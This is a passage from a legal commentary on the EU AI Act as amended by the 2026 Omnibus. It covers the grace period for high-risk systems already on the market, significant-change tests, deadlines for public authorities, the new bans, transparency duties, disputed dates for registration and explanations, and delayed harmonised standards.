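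If a system in both annexes qualifies for the exemption in Article 6(3), only the date of 2 August 2028 applies to it. The exemption removes the system's high-risk status under Annex III but does not affect Article 6(1).

The overlap is more confusing for products in Section B. Suppose that a car recognises anger in the driver's face and slows down to prevent an accident. The system is a safety component of a car, and Annex III lists emotion recognition. Recital 18 covers only Section A, so it doesn't help here. Under Article 2(2), "only" a few articles apply to high-risk AI in Section B products. Article 6(2) is not among them, which, read literally, would free the carmaker from the Annex III duties entirely. But the article on banned practices is not among them either, and the legislators can hardly have meant to lift the bans for cars. Relying on the literal wording would be a considerable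 risk, so the cautious date for this system is also 2 December 2027.

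## Systems already on the market and systems used by public authorities

A high-risk system already on the market when its application date arrives is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This grace period, set out in Article 111(2) of the AI Act, has no end date for systems sold to private customers. It also covers systems "put into service", which includes those an organisation builds for itself. For example, it covers a CV sorter that a retailer develops for its own use and starts using in 2027.

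The grace period covers "operators", a term that includes both deployers and providers. An employer that uses an exempt CV sorter in 2029 therefore has no duty under the AI Act to assign trained people to oversee it or to tell applicants about it. The bans in Article 5 still apply to everyone.

Taken literally, the exemption is even broader, because Article 111(2) covers the whole Act except the bans. Since August 2026, the Act's transparency rules have required a shopping centre that uses cameras to read its customers' emotions to tell them so. If the software became exempt in December 2027, that duty would end on the day the stricter rules begin. A court is unlikely to accept such an odd result, so the shopping centre should keep informing its customers.

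### How the cutoff moved

The original Article 111(2) had a single cutoff, 2 August 2026, for all high-risk systems. The new wording, printed beside the old in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, ties the cutoff to "the date of application of Chapter III". This phrase is imprecise because parts of Chapter III, such as the rules on notified bodies, already apply. But recital 39 of the Omnibus refers to the time before the "relevant provisions" apply, which must mean the high-risk duties. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) likewise gives 2 December 2027 as the cutoff for Annex III systems. On the same reading, the cutoff for Annex I systems is 2 August 2028.

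| High-risk systems | Old cutoff | New cutoff | Shift in the cutoff | Shift in the duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months | 16 months |
| Annex I | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 | 24 months | 12 months |

The revision delays the duties of manufacturers of regulated products by one year, but it extends the cutoff for exempting systems already on the market by two. Under the original Act, the cutoff was August 2026 and the duties began in August 2027, so a lift-door sensor first sold in spring 2027 would not have been exempt. Now a sensor first sold as late as 1 August 2028 is exempt.

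Some advice from spring 2026 still gives the old cutoff. After the deal of 7 May, Simmons & Simmons' *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* listed the cutoff as an open question. The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May gave the new application dates but kept 2 August 2026 as the cutoff. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published* concluded that systems launched between the old and new dates would not be exempt, saying that the Omnibus had not addressed the point. But *European Union's AI Omnibus Proposal Offers 10 Key Changes for Companies* (Van Eecke and Eastwood, 2025) had already listed the grace period among the proposal's clarifications. The published law settles the question, so companies can disregard the earlier cutoff.

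### One early sale covers later copies

Under Recital 39, a provider that lawfully placed at least one unit on the market before the cutoff may keep selling other units of the same type and model without further certification. EU product law normally applies the rules in force when each unit goes on sale, so without the recital the provider would lose the exemption for every unit sold after the cutoff. The wording of Article 111(2) is consistent with this, so a court would probably follow the recital.

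Neither law defines "type and model" for software. This poses little risk to a provider that sells the same program to every customer, but more to one that trains a separate scoring model for each, because a customer who signs up in 2028 gets a model that did not exist before the cutoff.

The first sale must also be lawful and take place in the EU. A medical device sold without the certificate required by device law would not count, and neither would a hiring tool sold only in the United States. Advertising a system is not enough, because the provider has to supply it, and a signed contract for unfinished software probably isn't enough either.

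Trial versions are harder to classify. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes "private previews", in which developers give selected business customers early access to a new version. It is unclear whether such a preview places the system on the market. Developers would usually prefer that it didn't, because the Act exempts most testing before a product reaches the market. Shortly before the cutoff, they would prefer that it did, because the system would then qualify for the exemption for systems already on the market. But a company that tells the authorities in November 2027 that its preview is only a test will struggle to claim a year later that it was a market launch.

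### Which updates end the exemption

Article 111(2) does not define a significant change, and the law firm Cobalt concluded in July 2026 that companies face some uncertainty about what counts as one. The Act's *Recital 177*, reproduced by the European Commission, offers a starting point by treating a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification".

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after the first sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alter its intended purpose. For ordinary high-risk systems, such a change requires a new conformity assessment.

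This definition fits exempt systems badly. It compares a change with what the provider planned in its first conformity assessment, which an exempt system never needed. Schnurr finds the same difficulty with general-purpose chatbots, which also have no initial assessment to compare against. The definition also depends on whether a change affects compliance with the requirements, which makes little sense for a system that never had to meet them. The most workable test is whether the change would have affected compliance if the requirements had applied, for example by making the system less accurate or causing it to treat some groups differently.

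Schnurr tests the definition on a retailer's hiring tool. If the retailer starts using it to assess employees for promotion, feeds it their performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos, he considers a substantial modification likely. He leaves several smaller changes open:

- **New settings.** The personnel department changes the scoring weights and lowers the score needed for the shortlist, using controls that the provider supplied. An exempt tool should usually survive this, because adjustable settings were part of its design from the start. But extreme settings could change the results as much as a new model would.
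- **More types of job.** The retailer uses a tool designed for entry-level jobs to fill all its vacancies. The design stays the same, so the question is whether the provider intended the tool for those jobs.
- **Retraining.** The retailer retrains the tool every so often on the latest twelve months of applications, which may slightly change how it scores different groups.
- **A new underlying model.** The provider replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, and accuracy changes a lot. This probably ends the exemption.

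Retraining is the hardest of these. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after its sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined and documented them at the initial conformity assessment. A provider of an exempt system can't rely on this rule directly, but before the cutoff it can similarly document how it retrains the system, on what kind of data, and how far the results may shift. An authority would not have to accept that document, but the document would be better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

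Nobody can guarantee in advance how a deep learning system will change when it learns from new data, as Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They know of no technique that reliably limits the change beforehand, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A provider therefore has to test the system after each retraining, whatever changes it had planned.

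Ordinary maintenance is less likely to end the exemption. Schnurr cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. A security patch should therefore leave the exemption intact. But the European Commission's *Recital 128* lists a new operating system among the changes that may affect compliance, so even technical work that users never notice is worth checking.

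The exemption may not last long for products built on another company's language model. Model developers retire old versions, and the provider of the hiring tool must then switch to a newer one. If the switch significantly changes how the tool ranks people, the exemption ends, even if the provider did not want to switch.

Some systems change their behaviour without any change to their own design. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital program calculates each patient's risk before surgery, and another company's program uses the result to determine when to alert nurses after the operation. An update to the first program can make the alerts less reliable. Article 111(2) concerns changes in a system's design, so the alert program would probably stay exempt even if it became more dangerous.

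artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96* lists substantial modification among the subjects on which the Commission must publish guidelines. Schnurr suggests that these include examples of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical devices does. That guidance is an especially good model for Article 111(2), because it concerns a similar transition, in which devices certified under the old law could stay on sale if their makers did not change them significantly.

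### Records of the date and the design

The Act does not require any specific records for the grace period, but a provider that relies on it should expect an authority to ask for proof. The best evidence of the date a system was placed on the market is a contract and an invoice, together with a log showing when the first customer in the EU received the software or gained access to it.

To document the design, the provider should archive the code, model and settings as they stood just before the cutoff, with a digital fingerprint that would reveal later alterations. It should also keep the instructions and sales material, because they establish the intended purpose. Every later change should be recorded with its date and the reasons for considering it minor. If the model belongs to another company, the provider may be unable to archive it but should at least record its exact version.

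Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring change in general-purpose models by giving the old and new versions the same tasks and comparing their answers. This method would also work here. A provider could have the tool rank the same thousand invented CVs after every update. The study leaves open how much difference makes a model new, so the test cannot settle the legal question, but it would show whether an update that the provider calls minor has changed which CVs reach the shortlist.

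Customers also need some of this evidence. An employer that buys an old product in 2028 has its own duties if the exemption does not apply, so it should ask for written confirmation of when the product was first sold and of any changes since.

### A hiring tool from 2027 to 2029

Suppose that a company sells software that ranks job applicants, only to private employers.

| Date | Event | High-risk duties |
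|---|---|---|
| 14 June 2027 | The first employer in the EU starts using the tool | None yet for anyone |
| 2 December 2027 | The duties start for Annex III systems | None for this tool |
| 6 March 2028 | The company sells the same version to a second employer | None for the company or either employer |
| 10 September 2029 | The company releases a new scoring model | All of them for the new version |

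The sale in March 2028 benefits from the one in June 2027 because the second employer receives the same type and model. A competitor that launches an almost identical tool that week must first complete a conformity assessment and register the product. Its customers also have deployer duties from the first day.

The new scoring model is almost certainly a significant change, because it affects how accurately the tool ranks people and which groups it favours. The company must have the documentation, risk management and bias checks ready before the release. It has to start this work before September 2029, because it must examine the training data before it trains the model. The employers' duties begin when they start using the new version.

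If the tool runs online, every customer probably switches to the new version on the same day. If the second employer keeps the old version on its own computers, that copy arguably remains exempt. It is less clear whether the company could keep selling the old version alongside the new one. Recital 39 allows further sales while the design remains unchanged, but it also requires full compliance from a provider that significantly changes the design. The safer course is to withdraw the old version from sale.

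Only changes made from the cutoff onward count, so the new model would also have been exempt if the company had supplied it to just one employer in November 2027.

### Public authorities: 2 August 2030

High-risk systems already on the market that are intended for public authorities lose their exemption on 2 August 2030, even if nobody has changed them. Both the provider and the authority must comply by then. Recital 177 gives "public accountability" as the reason for this stricter rule. The distinction is sensible because a rejected job applicant can try another employer, but someone who needs a benefit or a visa cannot choose a different authority.

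The later date for public authorities applies only to high-risk systems that were on the market before the cutoff, although Orrick extends it to "any type of AI system". A town that buys a newly launched CV sorter in 2028 has to comply at once, like a private employer. Soares gives the later date as 31 December 2030, which is the deadline for the EU's large databases.

The Omnibus moved the cutoff but kept the 2 August 2030 deadline. The gap between them has therefore shrunk from four years to two years and eight months for Annex III systems, and to two years for Annex I systems. A benefits office that buys an exempt system in November 2027 should make sure its contract requires the provider to make the system compliant by that deadline. Otherwise, the office may have to replace the system within three years.

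The Act does not define "public authority", so some buyers can't be sure whether they are one. A tax office clearly is. A private company that runs a hospital probably isn't, even though it may have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for a new system. Public universities could count in some countries and not in others, and should plan for the 2030 deadline.

Many providers sell the same product to towns and companies. If such a provider redesigns its product for 2030 and keeps only one version, its private customers will also lose the exemption, because the redesign is a significant change. The deadline for public authorities would then also protect people who apply to private employers. The provider could avoid this by maintaining two versions or by giving up its public customers.

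### The EU's border and police databases

Article 111(1) has a separate rule for AI components of the large EU databases listed in Annex X of the Act, which cover borders, visas, asylum and crime. Goodwin's *AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the example of the Schengen Information System, which police and border guards use to look up people and objects that other countries are searching for. A component that goes into service before 2 August 2027 must comply by 31 December 2030, whether or not its design changes. Until then, the regular evaluations of each database must take the Act's requirements into account.

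The Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems but did not amend these dates. The cutoff for database components originally came a year after those duties were due to begin, which gave the agencies extra time, but it now comes four months before they begin.

Suppose a component that helps officials examine visa applications goes into service in October 2027. Article 111(1) does not apply to it, because that paragraph covers only components in service before August 2027. Article 111(2) excludes "the systems referred to in paragraph 1", which could mean every AI component of these databases or only those in service before that cutoff. If it means every component, the visa tool has no grace period and must comply from 2 December 2027. If it means only the older ones, the tool comes under the general rule and has until 2 August 2030 because it is a system for public authorities. A component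 put into service in July 2027 would have until the end of 2030 on either reading.

This looks like an oversight. It affects few systems, but those systems help decide who may enter the EU. An agency that plans to introduce a component between August and December 2027 should prepare for the December date.

### Rewarding early release

Critics warned about the grace period before the Omnibus became law. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the Parliament, called it "a loophole" in an interview with Soares. He said it encourages companies to rush high-risk systems to market, especially the riskiest ones, because those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also warned of a possible race to market and said that many systems would never have to comply. Laura Caroli said that a hiring system sold before 2 December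 2027 could stay outside the rules "indefinitely".

The EU's data protection authorities had a similar concern in January 2026. According to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, they wanted the legislators to avoid long periods in which companies sell high-risk systems without the Act's safeguards.

Most hiring tools probably won't stay exempt indefinitely, since few companies will buy software in 2032 that nobody has significantly improved since 2027. An indefinite exemption is more realistic for a system that works well enough and is expensive to replace. The incentive to avoid the high-risk duties also continues after the cutoff. A provider that discovers in 2028 that its tool disadvantages older applicants might have to retrain it, and a large enough correction could make the tool subject to all of those duties. Equality law still forbids the discrimination,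 but the grace period makes fixing it more expensive.

The legislators argue in recital 177 that operators need legal certainty and time to adapt, and that people should be able to keep using systems they already have. Applying the rules to old systems could be very costly. For example, Article 10 covers how a provider collected and prepared its training data, so a provider that kept no records in 2023 may have to assemble new data and retrain the system. Its customers, who bought a lawful product, would also have to stop using it or pay for a replacement.

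This is a good argument for exempting the copies that customers already have, but a much weaker one for exempting new sales. A company that sells an old CV sorter to a new customer in 2029 will have known since July 2026 when the duties would start, and the customer could buy a compliant product instead. Recital 39 protects that sale as fully as the one from 2027.

The legislators could have limited the exemption without requiring an immediate redesign. They could have set a final date for compliance, as they did for other old products in Article 111. General-purpose models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027, existing generators of synthetic content have a short transition, and old high-risk systems for public authorities have until 2030. Only old high-risk systems for private customers have no final date. The legislators could also have kept the cutoff at 2 August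 2026, as Slaughter and May expected them to do. Companies would still have had until December 2027 to comply, but they could not have gained a lasting exemption by launching a product during the delay.

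## Duties that kept their own dates

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left most of the AI Act's other dates unchanged. The bans and the rules for general-purpose models already applied when the Omnibus became law, and most of the remaining rules began on 2 August 2026 as planned. Companies that neither sell nor use high-risk AI therefore gained almost no time. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, warns organisations not to be misled by headlines containing the word "delayed". The law firm Steptoe also notes that the Omnibus does not suspend any duty that already applied.

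| Date | What applies | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The eight original bans | Providers and deployers |
| 2 February 2025 (reworded 27 July 2026) | Support for staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models | Developers of those models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission fines for breaching those duties | Developers of those models |
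| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties in Article 50 | Providers and deployers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | Providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-made intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material | Providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox | Member states |

### Bans and AI literacy

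The original bans cover practices such as social scoring, indiscriminately collecting face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work. They have no grace period. The European Commission confirms that they apply to every AI system, regardless of when it came onto the market. The maximum fine for breaking them is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the cap for breaching the high-risk duties.

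According to the law firm Reed Smith, enforcement of the bans formally began on 2 August 2026. The Act's rules on fines had already applied for a year by then, but the chapter that gives national authorities most of their powers to investigate AI systems applied only from that date, the Act's general start date. A company that ignored a ban in 2025 was breaking the law even if no authority could yet investigate it.

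The duty on AI literacy has also applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026 they have had to "take measures to support the development" of that knowledge, and the European Parliament and Council added that they do not have to guarantee any individual's level. An employer that gives its recruiters a suitable course now complies even if one of them learns little. Doing nothing still breaches the Act, whether or not the employer's AI is high-risk.

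The AI Office has kept a public collection of AI literacy practices since February 2025. Copying a practice from it does not create a presumption of compliance, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, but the collection indicates what the Commission expects.

### General-purpose models

Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers of models that were already on the market on 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

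The Commission could not fine these developers in the first year. The amended *Article 113* excludes Article 101, which contains the fines, from the rules that began to apply in August 2025. Article 101 therefore applied from the general date of 2 August 2026, and the Commission can now impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties stay with the model's developer. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model does not usually take them over, but benefits from them because it will need the developer's information for its own high-risk documentation.

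### Transparency under Article 50

Article 50 contains four main duties, two for providers and two for deployers. A provider must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. A deployer must tell people when it uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

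These duties apply whether or not a system is high-risk, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes for chatbots. According to Reed Smith, content made before 2 August 2026 does not need to be marked or labelled retroactively.

The Commission published its guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026, thirteen days before the duties began. Late guidance was one of the official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, but the legislators kept the date for Article 50. This difference is easier to defend for chatbot notices than for machine-readable marking, because a notice takes only one sentence while marking requires engineering work.

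Marking is the only one of the four duties with a transition period. Under Article 111(4), providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply, because, according to Recital 38, they needed time to adapt without disrupting the market. A provider that launched an image generator on 3 August had to mark its output from the first day.

The transition gave deployers no extra time either. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the transition does not extend to the other transparency duties, including those for deepfakes. An advertising agency that used an old video generator in October 2026 to make a deepfake of a politician had to disclose that the video was artificial, even though the generator's provider did not yet have to mark it.

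### The new bans from 2 December 2026

The Omnibus added two bans to Article 5. The first covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Its main targets are "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a fake nude. The second covers AI systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material.

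A provider breaches these bans by selling a system intended to produce such material, or by selling one that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if it has such safeguards. The recitals mention filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, checking outputs and acting on reports of misuse.

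The text is less clear about how well the safeguards must work. Article 5 calls for measures that "reliably prevent" the material, while Recital 12 also accepts state-of-the-art measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The recital's standard is more realistic because users keep finding ways around image generators' safeguards. But a recital cannot override an article, so a provider whose system repeatedly produces such images should not rely on the recital.

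Deployers breach the bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. A photographer who retouches landscapes with a poorly protected generator does not breach them. The AI Act does not cover a private person who uses an app to make a fake nude image of a classmate, because someone acting for purely personal reasons is not a deployer. Criminal law may apply to that person, and the app's provider is still subject to the ban.

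The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish depictions, material that shows no identifiable person, or edits that do not expose more of the body, such as replacing the background. The ban on child sexual abuse material does not apply where national law permits the activity, for example when police investigate a crime or testers check whether a system's safeguards work.

These bans are new and had no date before December 2026, although Reed Smith writes that they "have been postponed" to then. Providers had just over four months to prepare after the Omnibus entered into force. Unlike the marking duty, the bans apply equally to old and new systems.

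### National sandboxes by 2 August 2027

A regulatory sandbox lets a company develop and test an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it. Each member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, and the European Commission had not proposed to move it. In its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a December presentation to member states' representatives, the Commission still told them to be ready by August 2026.

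A sandbox is most useful to a company before the company's duties begin. The new dates are an improvement on the original calendar, under which sandboxes and the rules for Annex III systems were due on the same day. But if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company there will have only four months to test a CV-sorting system before the rules apply on 2 December 2027, while a maker of medical devices will have a year.

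### High-risk duties outside the postponed sections

The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but other parts of the Act also impose duties concerning high-risk systems. Three of them matter most:

- Article 49 requires providers to register most Annex III systems in the EU database before selling them.
- Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights law, to the national authority, usually within 15 days.
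- Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision.

Article 113 sets no separate date for any of these, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applies. But the rules in Article 6 that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet.

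On a literal reading, the three duties already bind companies. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, an entry in a database of digital laws, records that the registration duty "formally remains applicable" from August 2026. When the legislators revised Article 113, they kept Article 6(5) out of the postponement and gave Articles 102 to 110 a new date, so they could easily have postponed Articles 49, 73 and 86 as well.

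The Omnibus also uses the term "high-risk" for systems that Article 6 does not yet classify. Under recital 9, providers of high-risk systems should already be able to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias in preparation for the new rules. That would make little sense if no high-risk systems existed yet, but the argument is not decisive because the same permission covers providers of other AI systems under similar conditions.

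The European Commission reads the Act differently. In its December 2025 presentation, it said that no system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies. It said that duties outside the postponed sections, such as those in Article 86, "may already apply" but "do not yet have practical effect" because nobody is subject to them. The Commission was commenting on its proposal, but its reasoning also applies to the final law, which postpones the same three sections. However, the slides do not bind authorities or courts.

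Other parts of the Omnibus support the Commission. Article 72, which is also outside the postponed sections, requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan, which fits a duty starting in December 2027 much better than one that started in August 2026. For machinery, the legislators want equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 to apply by 2 August 2028, in line with the high-risk rules.

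The literal reading is weakest for registration. To register a system, the provider must submit a copy of its declaration that the system meets the high-risk requirements, which do not apply yet. The Omnibus has also postponed Article 16, which repeats the registration duty.

Incident reporting could work on its own, because a provider can report a death without having followed Articles 8 to 15. In September 2025 the European Commission announced that the reporting rules would apply from August 2026, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from the same date. Both statements came before the Omnibus proposal, when the rest of the Annex III duties were also due then, so they don't settle whether reporting kept its August 2026 date.

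The literal reading is strongest for the right to an explanation, because an employer doesn't need a technical standard to explain why it rejected someone. Article 86 also refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", which anyone can look up.

Even so, the closest scholarly analysis tends to support the Commission's position. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, an opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) concluded that the right does not cover listed systems that qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), mainly because Article 86 still requires a high-risk system. If the right depends on the exemption in Article 6, it presumably depends on the classification there as well. They also agree with other scholars that Article 86 belongs beside the deployer duties in Article 26, where the Omnibus would have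 postponed it.

But Wendehorst and Dorffner wrote before the Omnibus and did not consider this question. They also point out that people want an explanation mainly to judge whether they can challenge a decision, and someone rejected in 2026 needs one as much as someone rejected in 2028.

A literal reading must also include the grace period in Article 111(2), which covers the whole Act except the bans. Every system on sale today reached the market before December 2027, so the same reading could exempt it from Articles 49, 73 and 86 anyway.

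The Commission's reading is probably right about registration but more open to challenge on explanations. Until the EU's Court of Justice rules, a cautious company can report serious incidents and answer requests for explanations as if the duties applied, since both cost little compared with a dispute.

### A chatbot that interviews applicants

Suppose a private retailer has used a chatbot since May 2026 to interview job applicants and score their answers. A recruiter then decides whom to invite. The retailer bought the chatbot from a software company, which built it on another developer's general-purpose model.

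| Duty | Who must comply | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Not inferring applicants' emotions from their faces or voices | Software company and retailer | 2 February 2025 |
| Supporting staff's AI literacy | Software company and retailer | 2 February 2025 |
| Documenting the underlying model | Model developer | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for a model released before then |
| Making sure applicants know they are talking to AI | Software company | 2 August 2026 |
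| Marking the chatbot's text as AI-generated | Software company | 2 December 2026 |
| Registering the chatbot and reporting serious incidents | Software company | Disputed: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |
| Explaining decisions to applicants who ask | Retailer | Disputed: 2 August 2026 or 2 December 2027 |
| Meeting Articles 8 to 15 and completing a conformity assessment | Software company | 2 December 2027 |
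| Overseeing the chatbot, keeping logs and telling applicants that it helps decide | Retailer | 2 December 2027 |

The duties in the last two rows will apply only if the chatbot's design changes significantly from December 2027 on, because it was on the market before then. If the retailer had developed the chatbot itself, it would also have the software company's duties.

Because the duties start on different dates, an applicant interviewed by an AI system in January 2027 must be able to tell that she is talking to a machine, but the AI Act will not yet require anyone to tell her that the system is also scoring her.

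If she is rejected and asks why, the retailer could cite the Commission's reading and refuse to give her an explanation under Article 86. If a court took the literal view, the recruiter's involvement would probably not exempt the retailer from explaining. Wendehorst and Dorffner read Article 86 as covering any use of a system that could significantly influence the decision, which is broader than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The retailer would do better to explain how the chatbot scored her and how much weight the recruiter gave the score. If the recruiter merely approved the chatbot's ranking, the GDPR may already entitle her to much of that information.

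## Preparing for the new deadlines: standards, guidance and assessors

A company can write its own documentation and test its own system, but it depends on others for technical standards, official guidance and, in some cases, an outside assessor. As of early December 2026, a year before the rules for Annex III systems apply, most of these are not ready. The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, and only the quality management standard has legal effect so far.

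### How the standards fell behind

The Commission sent its request to the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. They missed both that deadline and the extended deadline of August 2025, which the Commission set in June 2025.

The second deadline was never realistic. A draft European standard must go through a public enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment, before it is approved and published. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) reported that in April 2025 the committee still expected its drafts to enter this enquiry one after another over the summer. Even a draft that entered in July could not have been published as a standard by August. The newsletter also mentions that the experts had so much work that the committee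 issued a paper with tips on managing stress.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to let a standard skip the final vote if the result of the enquiry is positive, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee deals with any comments in the next version, and work on that version begins immediately after publication. This saves time, but a company that builds its processes on the first version may have to revise them fairly soon.

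The quality management standard, EN 18286, was about to enter its enquiry at that point. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and published it in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Official Journal cited it on 14 October. The European Parliament's research service gives the month of the citation, rather than July, as the month of publication. Companies could buy the standard from July, but those that follow it are presumed to comply with the law only once it has been cited. Between publication and citation, the Commission checks whether a standard accurately reflects the Act (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

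EN 18286 took a little under a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation in the Official Journal. At the same pace, another standard would have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be cited before 2 December 2027. To give companies six months to work with it, the enquiry would have had to start by the middle of 2026. One standard is a weak basis for a forecast. Later ones could go faster now that the people involved know the procedure. They could also go slower, because agreeing on when a data set is representative is harder than agreeing on how a company should organise its paperwork.

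### Where each standard stands

*AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the committee's main projects. In October 2026, the European Parliament's research service reported that all the requested standards except EN 18286 were still in development.

| Requested area | Article of the AI Act | Main project | State in October 2026 |
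|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 | In development |
| Transparency for users | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281 for computer vision, ISO/IEC 23282 for language | In development |
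| Robustness | 15 | None listed under that name | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

The prefix "pr" marks a draft standard, and the drafts are at different stages. When EN 18286 reached its enquiry, the international logging standard had already reached consensus and was a few weeks from its ballot, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, CEN and CENELEC expected the risk management standard to enter its enquiry "soon", according to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*. That standard was still listed as a draft in July 2026.

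The risk management draft covers the steps that Article 9 requires. It also requires the provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. A provider can start writing these criteria before the standard is final, because Article 9 will require it to judge the remaining risks in any case.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the quality management standard "changes everything". That overstates the effect of a standard that supports a single article of the Act. A company that follows EN 18286 when building a CV sorter has good procedures for developing and monitoring it, but gets no presumption that the sorter is accurate or treats women and men equally.

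A company also cannot rely on ISO/IEC 42001, the older international standard for AI management that many already use. The European Commission considers the standard's goals and definitions out of line with the quality management system that the Act requires, so it asked for a new standard. A company with an ISO certificate has probably done some of the work, but it should compare the two standards clause by clause.

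It is hard for outsiders to tell when the remaining standards will arrive. According to a letter from the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in the EU institutions, the Commission told a complainant that it could not share the committee's minutes with the public for data protection and copyright reasons. The Ombudsman took up the matter again on 27 November 2026 in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. Companies can send experts to the committee through their national standards body, but a small company can rarely spare one, so it may learn that a standard is late only after the expected date has passed.

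### What companies can do without standards

The duties apply with or without standards. If a provider follows a cited standard, an authority has to show that the system doesn't comply. Without a cited standard, the provider has to explain why its own solution is good enough.

The best preparation is to write that explanation while making the decisions. For example, Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The provider of a CV sorter could record how often experienced recruiters disagree with one another about the same applications, use that rate to limit how often the sorter may disagree with them, and keep the test results. An authority may still find the limit too generous, but it will be able to examine how the provider chose it.

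Draft standards help with this because they show what the experts consider reasonable, although they may change and give no presumption of conformity. Anyone may comment on them during the enquiry, which the national standards bodies organise, according to slides published by the Council of the EU. Several international standards are already complete, including the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality and the 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, but they also give no presumption of conformity.

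Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards organisations miss their deadline or deliver inadequate standards. It must also expect that no suitable standard will be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable period. Providers that follow common specifications get the same presumption of conformity as they would from following a standard. Providers that use a different solution must justify that it is at least equivalent, so common specifications are somewhat harder to ignore than standards.

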